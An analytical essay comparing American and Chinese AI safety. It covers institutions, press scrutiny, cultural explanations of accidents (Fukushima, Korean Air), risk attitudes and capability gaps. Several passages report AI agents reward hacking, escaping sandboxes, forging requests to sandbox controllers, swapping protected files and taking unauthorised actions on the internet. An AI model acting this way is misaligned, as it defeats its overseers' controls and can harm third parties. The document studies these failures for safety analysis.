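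A high rating in any one area triggers the stricter conditions, even if the model is mediocre overall. The written policy addresses Hashim's main complaint, since DeepSeek now promises to test each model in the form that anyone could download. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models. It is not yet known whether DeepSeek will hold back a model it wants to release.

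The state may also be partly responsible for the turn. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, China would restrict its best models for the sake of national power, and safety abroad would be a side effect.

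The open-weights argument would fail as a claim about China if leading Chinese AI companies kept their best models closed while American challengers published theirs. Alibaba's decision is a step in that direction.

### Who can expose a fault

Remler describes China as a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers". If so, faults in Chinese AI may go uncorrected because nobody outside the company and the government can reveal them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, and journalists reported the warnings OpenAI had missed. It is hard to name Chinese organisations that would investigate Alibaba in this way.

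The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, who is otherwise sympathetic to Chinese efforts, says the deepest structural difference between the two countries lies in the institutions behind their AI safety research. Much of the American research grew out of small non-profits in which a few people with an unpopular idea found one rich patron. In China, university researchers on institutional career paths do the equivalent work. One Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety told him that *AI 2027*, a much-discussed American scenario of runaway AI, was "too political" to read.

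The Chinese government has also not set up an independent inspector. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes dates from February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that it mainly represents China abroad. The Standard reports that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. The government relies on developers' legal duties, official standards, security assessments and outside testing.

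Outside testing includes some public criticism of Chinese models. Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, scores 47 leading models on capability and safety and publishes the results in Chinese and English. Chinese models do not do well in the comparison, and the podcast's host saw no sign that the group had trouble publishing the results. Concordia also counts 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from a couple a month in 2023.

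The Chinese press also exposes companies' safety failures. Colville relies on its reporting when he uses the story of Hello Auto to show commerce overriding safety. A test vehicle from the self-driving car venture ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province in late 2025. The business magazine Caixin quoted insiders who called it China's first serious self-driving accident. Jiemian News found an earlier collision and quoted an insider who said the company could not have gathered enough road data in six months.

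These replies cover only what outsiders can see. Car crashes happen in public, and anyone with enough computing power can test a published model. But if an agent escapes inside a company's laboratory, the public finds out only if the company, an employee or a victim speaks up, so whistleblowers matter most in such cases. American scrutiny has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since METR and Redwood studied the July incident on terms agreed with OpenAI.

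This is the most purely institutional of the three arguments and the hardest to test. A short list of known Chinese incidents cannot refute it, because few incidents would become public if it were true. Better evidence against it would be a case in which a Chinese employee, journalist or researcher revealed a serious failure inside an AI company, suffered no punishment, and saw the company correct it.

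### The dispute over China as a leader in governance

In late 2025, the scientific journal Nature published *China is leading the world on AI governance*, an opinion article urging other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed the organization that July to coordinate regulation. The article argued that AI models can fail in unpredictable ways and that such a body is "in all countries' interests". A related Nature news report, summarised in Briefly's *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation*, contrasted China's ambitions with the American emphasis on deregulation.

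Colville, writing for the China Media Project, responded that governments should judge China by the failures of its models rather than by the number of its rules. He asked why, if China regulates AI so heavily, a trick that OpenAI blocked long ago still works on Chinese chatbots. He also questioned Beijing's motives. China's 2017 AI plan treated international standing as the main benefit of the technology, ahead of security and economic growth. An expert commentary published with the 2025 safety framework said that the framework would help "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand globally. Colville concluded that China should be expected to put national strategy first when it conflicts with safety.

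The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Nature was writing about rules and diplomacy, while Colville was writing about outcomes, and a country with many rules can still have bad outcomes. He also accepts that China must take part in international talks and objects only to it leading them. His point about motives is weaker than his point about results, since a government that wants foreign customers to trust its AI has a reason to make it trustworthy.

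Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia, became founding signatories of Beijing's organisation on 16 July 2026, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, which opposes the effort. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that has long warned of AI escaping control, presents official statements as evidence that China wants to cooperate. *From innovation to deployment* finds that China's international commitments still lack operational substance.

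Statements are easy to make, so it matters more whether Beijing will slow its own companies down. The Cognitive Revolution's host points out that it has done so once. For about six months in 2023, Chinese companies with chatbots ready to launch had to wait while regulators wrote the standards. No American government has imposed a comparable delay on its whole industry. But those standards prioritized political content, so the delay doesn't show whether Beijing would accept another one to prevent a danger that did not threaten the Party.

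## The view that national culture causes accidents or shapes how risk is judged

The critics of American and Chinese AI mostly blame institutions, such as markets, laws or a ruling party. Another explanation puts the cause in people's values. Writers have applied it mainly to nuclear plants and airliners, whose accidents investigators have studied in great detail, so those industries allow a better test of it than AI does. It is a chain of three claims:

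1. People in different countries hold different values, which change slowly if at all.
2. Engineers, pilots and managers bring those values to work, where they affect decisions about safety.
3. The same kind of technology therefore fails more often in some countries than in others.

A country's unusual values may have little effect inside a well-run company, and a bad habit may cause few accidents if the equipment makes up for it. If nationality, values, decisions and failures form a simple chain, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, then the correlation between nationality and failures is only 0.125 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

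### How researchers measure national culture

Most research on culture and accidents uses the national culture scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who began by surveying IBM employees. According to *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017), the survey started with 30 countries, and later work extended the rankings to almost 80. Hofstede derived four dimensions from answers that rose and fell together from country to country. Three of them are individualism (an emphasis on personal achievement), uncertainty avoidance (a preference for formal rules over change), and masculinity (competitiveness and assertiveness).

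The fourth dimension, power distance, matters most in the debate about safety. It is the degree to which people accept that some have more power than others and defer to those who do. Hofstede calculated a country's score from three survey questions:

Power distance = 135 − 25*a* + *b* − *c*

Here *a* is employees' average answer, from 1 (very often) to 5 (very seldom), when asked how often staff are afraid to disagree with their managers. The variable *b* is the percentage who describe their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and *c* is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them. The United States scores 40, Japan 54, South Korea 60 and China 80. The Chinese figure is a later estimate, because the IBM survey did not cover mainland China.

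The score partly records how companies manage their staff, because two of its three questions are about what happens at work and only the one on the preferred boss is about what employees value. If countries with high scores have more accidents, bad management could be the reason.

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known criticism of Hofstede in 2002. He objected that IBM's staff were not typical of their countries, and that in some countries fewer than 200 of them had answered the questionnaire. He also rejected the assumption that each nation has a single culture that a questionnaire can detect. Hofstede replied that comparing employees of one company in similar jobs was useful because it left nationality as the main difference between them. This is a reasonable defence of comparing national averages, but using those averages to predict how a particular engineer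 or company will behave would be an ecological fallacy.

### Fukushima and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor. In his preface to the English edition of its 2012 report, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He attributed it fundamentally to "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, and groupism. He wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts.

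That passage did not appear in his message to Japanese readers. Kurokawa responded in the Associated Press's *Japan nuke probe head defends report* that he had made similar points elsewhere in the Japanese text. Gerald Curtis, a Japan specialist at Columbia University, called blaming culture "the ultimate cop-out", because it means nobody has to take responsibility. *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima* (2012), a post on a forum for scholars of Japan, contrasted the preface's fatalism with the specific, correctable errors the inquiry had found. Regulators were too close to the industry, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had ignored tsunami warnings.

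Kurokawa's own examples of the Japanese "mindset" were largely institutional arrangements, which a country can change without first changing what its people value. He told the Associated Press about comfortable jobs for retired bureaucrats, half a century of one-party rule, and employees who took lifetime posts for granted.

Kurokawa's claim that other Japanese would have done the same can be checked against another plant. Onagawa, also on Japan's north-east coast, belongs to the Tohoku Electric Power Company. It had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and reactors of a similar design. Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Culture in TEPCO and Tohoku Electric Power Company*, compared the two:

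| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tohoku Electric | TEPCO |
| Distance from the epicentre | 123 km | 183 km |
| Height of the tsunami | 14.3 m | 13.1 m |
| Height of the site | 14.7 m | 10 m |
| Result | Safe shutdown | Three meltdowns |

The difference in height came from decisions the companies made decades earlier. TEPCO cut 25 metres off a 35-metre natural sea wall in 1967, which saved construction costs and made it easier to bring in equipment. Tohoku Electric expected a tsunami of about 3 metres but built almost five times higher. Its vice-president at the time, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on protection against natural disasters despite constant disagreement. The company kept checking its estimate, raising it to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. When researchers told TEPCO that its own estimate was too low, it lobbied and put forward alternative studies.

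Some of Onagawa's success may be due to timing and luck. Its first reactor opened in 1984, 13 years after Fukushima Daiichi's, and by these figures the wave came within 40 centimetres of the top of the site. One well-run company is also not enough to rule out that Japanese culture makes badly run ones more common. But its record contradicts Kurokawa's suggestion that other Japanese people would have produced the same result. *Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station* (2020) credits three safety cultures, for nuclear, earthquake and tsunami risks, all of which developed within Japanese national culture over the plant's life.

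Other evidence weighs against Japanese values as the cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the accident could have been prevented if TEPCO and the regulator had followed international best practice. Japan is also not an extreme case on Hofstede's power distance scale. France scores 68, runs more than 50 reactors and has not had a disaster like Fukushima, although it does not face comparable tsunamis.

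Kurokawa later put more weight on institutions. In *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge* (2021), he and the engineer Najmedin Meshkati blamed lax regulation and TEPCO's poor safety culture, problems they called "far from unique to Japan". They gave Onagawa as the contrasting case. They described the accident as a textbook example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to supervise it. They still thought that TEPCO's habits reflected a Japanese respect for hierarchy. On this view, a company can resist the influence of national culture.

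### Korean Air

The most widely read argument that culture causes accidents is "The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes", a chapter of the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers*. Between 1988 and 1998, Korean Air lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, against 0.27 for United Airlines. Gladwell attributes much of the difference to junior pilots' deference to their captains.

Gladwell's main example is Korean Air flight 801, which hit a hill near Guam airport in August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. It was raining, the captain was exhausted, and a guidance system at the airport was out of service. The captain planned to land by sight and had not prepared an alternative. The first officer asked whether it was raining more, and the flight engineer remarked that the weather radar had helped a lot. Gladwell interprets both remarks as warnings from men who felt unable to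 speak plainly to a superior. He also cites a survey that ranked South Korean pilots second in power distance, behind Brazilians.

Investigators found a wider set of causes than Gladwell did for this crash, the best-known one attributed to Korean culture. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* blames the captain for preparing and flying the approach badly, and the other two crew members for failing to check what he did, which fits Gladwell's account. But it also lists fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training as contributing factors, whereas National Geographic (2013) quotes Gladwell as saying that poor training was not the airline's problem. The report also found that the American aviation regulator contributed to the crash by deliberately restricting a system at Guam that warns of aircraft flying too low.

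Patrick Smith, an airline pilot and Salon columnist (2008), agreed that friction between captains and first officers had contributed to several accidents, but thought Gladwell made too much of culture. In a passage that survives in a forum post, *Taking Malcolm Gladwell to Task*, Smith listed language and technical problems and a failure to follow procedures as factors, and suspected that the most important was "the personality dynamic within that particular crew".

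A blogger on Korean affairs asked in *My thoughts on Gladwell's response* (2013) why Gladwell had interviewed so many pilots but no Korean one. The blogger also objected that attacks had brought down three of the planes on Gladwell's list of Korean Air crashes. Soviet fighters shot at two that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and a bomb destroyed the third. The attacks took place in 1978, 1983 and 1987, before the period the loss rates cover, so they weaken the list but not the statistic. The flight engineer was also about 15 years older than the captain, which complicates Gladwell's argument because Koreans defer to age as well as rank.

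In 2000 Korean Air hired David Greenberg from the American airline Delta to run its flight operations. Greenberg tested the crews' English, made English the airline's working language, and gave the training to a Boeing subsidiary. Gladwell wrote in 2008 that the airline's safety record had been spotless since 1999. Wei's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes Smith, who wrote after another Korean airline's crash in 2013 that Korean aviation was "very different today". Smith pointed to a 2008 assessment by the UN's aviation agency that ranked South Korea's safety standards highest.

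South Korean society cannot have changed nearly as fast as the airline did. Gladwell argues that speaking English let the pilots step outside their culture's hierarchy. It is at least as likely that better training and stricter procedures would have helped pilots of any nationality. The airline changed its language, training and procedures at about the same time, so its recovery does not show which change mattered most. Under either explanation, a company can overcome whatever habits its staff bring from home, as Gladwell himself says.

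### Accidents across many countries

Studies of many countries avoid the problem of picking a striking case. Soeters and Boer (2000), in *Culture and flight safety in military aviation*, compared 14 NATO air forces by aircraft lost per 10,000 flying hours. Loss rates correlated positively with power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and negatively with individualism. Soeters and Boer found similar results when they allowed for the share of accidents due to mechanical failure.

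With only fourteen countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The three dimensions also overlap, since countries that score high on individualism tend to score low on power distance. Air forces also differ in wealth, aircraft and missions, and some of those differences may correlate with the culture scores.

Enomoto and Geisler tried to separate culture from wealth, using data on plane accidents in 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. They estimated how the number of accidents varied with the number of flights, income per person, freezing weather and one cultural dimension at a time. Among countries with similar income and air traffic, a power distance score ten points higher was associated with about five more accidents over the 43 years. An extra $10,000 of income per person was associated with about six fewer.

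But the number of flights explained most of the variation between countries, and power distance explained very little. The model with it accounted for 92.4 per cent of the variation. Replacing power distance with uncertainty avoidance, which had no clear effect, lowered that only to 92.1 per cent.

The adjustment for wealth is also weak. Income stood in for factors such as airport maintenance, on which there was too little data, but its correlation with maintenance spending was only 0.048 in the countries that had figures. The effect attributed to power distance may therefore be due to poorly maintained airports. Because the model adds the terms together, it predicts five more accidents for every ten points of power distance, whether a country has hardly any flights or millions.

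Cockpit recordings provide more direct evidence. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 crashes between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. They noted each time a crew member raised a danger and how the others responded. Crews spoke up in all but two of the crashes, so silence alone rarely explains a crash.

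Junior crew's readiness to speak up varied with national culture. They were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a concern for every 50-point increase in power distance. Among flights with any warnings, the Korean crash of 2013 accounted for the smallest share of them. But captains from countries with high power distance were no worse at listening to junior crew, and American captains also ignored warnings. On TWA flight 514, the first officer complained repeatedly that the altimeter was jumping around, but the captain was trying to see the ground and did not respond.

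The recordings also suggest that the same training can work differently in different countries. In the early 1980s, airlines began to train crews to share information and question one another. Crews' responses to warnings improved over the following decades, but mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance. This is some of the best evidence for a cultural effect, but Noort and colleagues had no recordings of normal flights, so they could not show that more deferential crews crash more often. They also knew where each airline was registered but not the nationality of its pilots.

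National culture may affect organisations as well as crews. In a survey of more than 6,000 air traffic staff across Europe, ratings of their organisations' safety culture varied with Hofstede's national culture scores and were highest in Northern Europe. The survey measured staff opinions about safety, not accident rates. Aviation research gives reasonable support to the claim that national values affect workplaces, but much less to the claim that they cause large differences in accidents.

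### Challenger and American accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from a booster rocket because the rubber seals in one of its joints had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. Officials at NASA, the American space agency, challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

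In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to the way NASA worked. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, found grounds to accept it and flew again, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Tight schedules, tight budgets and a division of work that left few people able to see the whole problem all encouraged it. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules.

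The same story could easily be told as one about deference, because experts raised a concern, their superiors objected, and the experts gave way. If Thiokol had been a Korean company, many readers would have thought of power distance. But the United States scores low on power distance, so either deference is common in low-scoring countries too, or organisations under pressure can create it whatever the national culture. OpenAI's conduct before the break-in at Hugging Face somewhat resembles Vaughan's account, since its staff let a test continue after a warning.

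Gladwell explains an American accident as Vaughan would, without his own appeal to national culture. In a footnote to his chapter, he describes the 1979 near-meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who showed how several small faults coincided. A writer probably notices the effects of departments, budgets and rules more easily in a familiar country, and may see a foreign company as typical of its nation.

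Blaming another country's culture is also reassuring. Ahmad, Verma and Giovannini (2021) recall in *Ten years after Fukushima* that after the Chernobyl disaster, the Western nuclear industry took an "us and them" view and maintained that such an accident could not happen at home. They warn that countries that think themselves exceptional miss the chance to learn from each other. People also blame their own countries, as Kurokawa did. South Korea's president said in 1999 that Korean Air's crashes were "a matter of the whole country".

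### Public attitudes to AI

The cultural argument about AI usually starts from opinion polls. For its 2024 *AI Monitor*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed almost 24,000 adults online in 32 countries. In China, 83 per cent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40 per cent in the United States and France and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

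The true gap may be smaller, because people who join online panels in China tend to be more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, and probably have more to gain from AI. But online polling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 2019 World Risk Poll, which used telephone and in-person interviews, also found that far fewer people in China than in the United States expected AI to do mostly harm.

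Wording and translation can also affect the result. People in some countries are more likely than people in others to agree with whatever statement an interviewer gives them. Answers to a question about "AI safety" are even harder to compare because the Mandarin word for "safety" also means "security". Pollsters can catch obvious errors by having a second translator translate the question back into the original language, but this does not guarantee that the answers are comparable across countries.

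Political caution may make Chinese poll answers more favourable to AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts Western policy, which often presents AI as a source of risk, with China's national AI plan, which presents it as a mission to strengthen the country. A Chinese respondent who criticises AI may therefore seem to be criticising the government. Many others may sincerely share the official optimism, or feel optimistic because AI has improved their lives. Researchers cannot distinguish between these reasons by asking only whether AI does more good than harm.

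The Lowy article is about how quickly institutions adopt AI. It draws on policy documents and conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals. That is too few people to show how people in any of the three countries judge risk. Differences in official language are also weak evidence about values, because governments write policy documents to win support for their policies.

### How Chinese and American people judge risk

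Experiments can test more precisely whether people in two countries judge risk differently. The decision researchers Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for a series of risky investments and how risky each one seemed. Their 1998 paper, *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception, but Cross-cultural Similarities in Attitudes Towards Perceived Risk*, reports that the Chinese students offered the highest prices and the Americans the lowest.

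The Chinese students also thought the investments less risky. Once Weber and Hsee allowed for that, most of the countries' apparent difference in appetite for risk disappeared, and most people in every country preferred investments that seemed safer to them. The students disagreed much more about how risky the investments were than about how much risk was acceptable. If the same is true of AI, shared test results might bring Chinese and American opinion closer without any change in values.

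A second paper, from 1999, found that Chinese students were more willing than Americans to take risks with money, but not with their health or academic work. Hsee and Weber suggested an explanation they called the cushion hypothesis, that Chinese people could more often count on relatives and friends to help them after a financial loss. This hypothesis gives little reason to expect a Chinese engineer to take more risks with an AI agent, since relatives and friends can't make up for the damage an agent does to strangers.

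Both groups of students also expected Americans to take more risks, but the experiment found the opposite. Popular beliefs about a nation's attitude to risk can be wrong even when people in that nation share them. However, the students were making small choices some 30 years ago, and China has changed a great deal since.

### What Chinese and American experts say

The views of AI experts bear more directly on the question than those of students or the public. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by leading scientists and officials in both countries. People in both countries warned of AI that escapes human control and of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would be catastrophic. The clearest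 difference was the Chinese concern with political content.

Wasil and Durgin deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their examples show that such concern exists in both countries but not how common it is in either. Chinese and American experts may also use similar words but disagree about how likely the danger is or how much to spend on preventing it.

Chinese experts cannot always say what they think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that they generally avoid contradicting Communist Party policy, and that some repeat messages officials have given them. They have more freedom on questions the Party has not yet settled. According to the essay, their warnings are probably not a performance for foreigners, because many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. American experts also have reasons to adjust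 what they say, especially if they work for a company that sells AI.

The essay also shows how much three prominent Chinese scientists differ:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that the right answer to a sharper spear was a stronger shield.
- Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same pace as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a graph when both grow equally.
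- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He sees a tension between making machines intelligent and making them obey. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he gains if others take the danger seriously.

The Shanghai laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, whereas the Beijing academy has not been a major producer of safety research, despite its chairman's warnings. Both are state-backed Chinese institutions led by people who speak about the risks, so neither national culture nor the leaders' stated attitudes can explain why their safety practices differ so much.

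### From public opinion to engineers

Even an accurate poll of the Chinese public would reveal little about Chinese engineers, because they are a small and unusual group who know far more than most people about how AI fails. People can think a technology does more good than harm and still test it carefully, as most aircraft engineers presumably do. Some Chinese respondents may be optimistic because they trust their government to keep AI under control.

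Americans are among the least enthusiastic about AI, so if public attitudes shaped engineering, American developers should be among the most cautious in the world. OpenAI's decisions before the July break-in do not fit that prediction. Many engineers at American companies also did not grow up with American attitudes. Wasil and Durgin cite an estimate that 26 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China and 28 per cent from the United States, and many of the Chinese researchers work for American companies.

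One way to test the cultural explanation is to follow people who change employers. When Greenberg left Korean Air, he took several of its flight engineers to a new freight airline and had them retrained alongside Western crews. According to Gladwell, the men were in their fifties and had spent up to 18 years at the bottom of Korean Air's hierarchy, yet all of them began to take the initiative. A comparable study in AI would examine whether researchers who move between Chinese and American companies keep their old habits or adopt those of their new employer.

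## The view that shared methods and capability matter more than country

Some researchers think that neither institutions nor culture explains much about AI failures. They give two arguments, which people often treat as one. The first is that developers everywhere train agents in similar ways, so the agents acquire similar faults. The second is that serious failures appear when agents reach a certain level of ability, whoever built them. If the training method causes a fault, it should already be visible in Chinese models, perhaps in a mild form. If a failure depends on ability, it should appear first in the most capable models, which are American.

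### Similar training, similar faults

Colville concluded from Chinese developers' 2026 papers that they were all struggling with reward hacking, much as OpenAI and Anthropic are. Some disclosed far more than others:

- DeepSeek gave the most detail, including how agents reached GitHub by indirect routes when they were denied direct access.
- Xiaomi and Z.ai reported agents looking for answers outside the test.
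- Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It did not mention the model's tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers.
- MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in the training of realistic chatbots, but did not mention whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

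DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), reports that agents searched the sandbox's logs for leftover answers, sent forged user requests to the program that controlled the sandbox, and tried to overwrite the command shell that program used. DeepSeek then restricted the files and communication channels the agents could reach. One agent tried to get around the restrictions by using a low-level command to swap the contents of a protected file with those of an unprotected one, which it could then read. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

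Some of DeepSeek's agents also fetched code from GitHub through a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet through a similar service. But not all the damage at DeepSeek came from cheating. One agent crashed its machine with an ordinary search of every file, and another mistakenly attacked its own sandbox during a hacking exercise.

American and Chinese coding agents take the same shortcuts. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes an audit by Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, that covered 731 attempts. In 57 per cent of the cases of reward hacking, the agent had copied the accepted fix from the public web. In another 9 per cent, it had found the fix in the project's stored history. Alibaba's Qwen team saw both behaviours in its own agents, which looked for fixes online in 7 per cent of all attempts and searched the project's history in 21 per cent.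 Searching the history did not raise the agents' success rate, probably because the team had already removed the answers from it.

Part of this similarity arises because developers in both countries train and test coding agents on bugs in real programs, and the fixes for those bugs are often public on GitHub.

The Qwen team write in *The Verification Horizon* that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched", and that developers have to keep rebuilding their automatic checks as agents improve. If this is right, the arguments about shared methods and capability are connected, because the training method creates the tendency to cheat and growing ability gives the agent more ways to do it.

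Models with similar training can still differ in how likely they are to cheat. In September, Alibaba's AI division compared its Qwen3.8 model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. According to Colville, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba was testing its own model against competitors' models, and it counted attempts without measuring whether they succeeded. But GLM-5.3 was probably not the most capable model in the test, so capability alone probably does not determine how often a model tries to escape.

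### Whether Chinese models are capable enough to fail in this way

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested on 17 September 2026 that the risks developers can perceive may depend on how capable their AI is. He told reporters that American developers may perceive a type of risk that "people in China or AI model providers in China cannot", according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*. He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, though he also called for balancing development with risk management.

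Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced AI, so it would profit if developers took Xu's advice. His account of the risks has more independent support. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, also thinks people at American companies "may see more dangerous things" because their models are more advanced. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, accepts that China may be only months behind and expects worrying behaviour from Chinese agents before long. Unlike Xu, she thinks going faster is the wrong answer for both countries.

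### How far behind Chinese models are

The most fully explained estimate of the capability lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method designed for school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

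Probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted this formula to results for 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

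CAISI measured the gap in months by finding an older American model with similar ability to DeepSeek V4: GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. But the figure is an average, and the gap varies widely by subject. V4 scored 90 per cent on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but an estimated 32 per cent on hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.

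The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports this estimate, which is about open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the best models at hacking. The Decoder gives the scores:

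| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models managed it six or seven times. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that K3's overall hacking score is quite uncertain because it rests on a single set of tests.

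K3 was much closer on general tests. The engineering newsletter codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3 scored 57.1 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An estimate based on general ability could therefore make a Chinese counterpart to the Hugging Face break-in seem closer than it is.

### What the view predicts

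If ability is what matters, Chinese agents should start to cause similar incidents when they become as capable as the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026. If they lag by four to eight months, that would happen between November 2026 and March 2027. It could easily be later, since the gap in hacking seems wider than the average gap, and OpenAI was running unreleased models for a long time. It could also be earlier, because Chinese companies have unreleased models too. The lack of a known Chinese incident of this kind by early December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the prediction.

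Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in July that Chinese models might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos "within the next few months" (reported in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Testers can check this forecast directly, without waiting for an accident.

In an early case in August, Kimi K3 reached the open internet during a test by Frontier Security, an American start-up. It copied the answer key from GitHub and read the solution, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach a list of websites that included GitHub. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports a dispute over how much the incident reflects the model and how much it reflects the test. The episode supports the claim that Chinese and American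 agents have the same habit. It is weak evidence about their ability, because K3 did not have to break into anything.

If this view is right, failures should also occur wherever people run very capable agents, including at organisations under no pressure to sell a product. AISI, a government testing body, had such a failure in late July, and commercial haste is a poor explanation for it. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's own report, in which AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The targets were real people and organisations, though the attacks failed and AISI knew of no harm.

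Different observations would refute the two arguments. Researchers could test the argument about training by giving Chinese and American models of similar ability the same tasks in the same sandbox, with a gap in its defences. If models from several companies in one country used the gap far less often than models from the other, similar training could not be the whole explanation.

The argument about ability would be much weaker if Chinese agents matched OpenAI's July agents at hacking, and companies ran them on a similar scale for a year or more without a serious incident. A lack of reports from the companies would not be enough to show this, since they might keep incidents private. A serious break-in by a much weaker agent would also count against the idea that such failures require a high level of ability.

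### How methods and models cross borders

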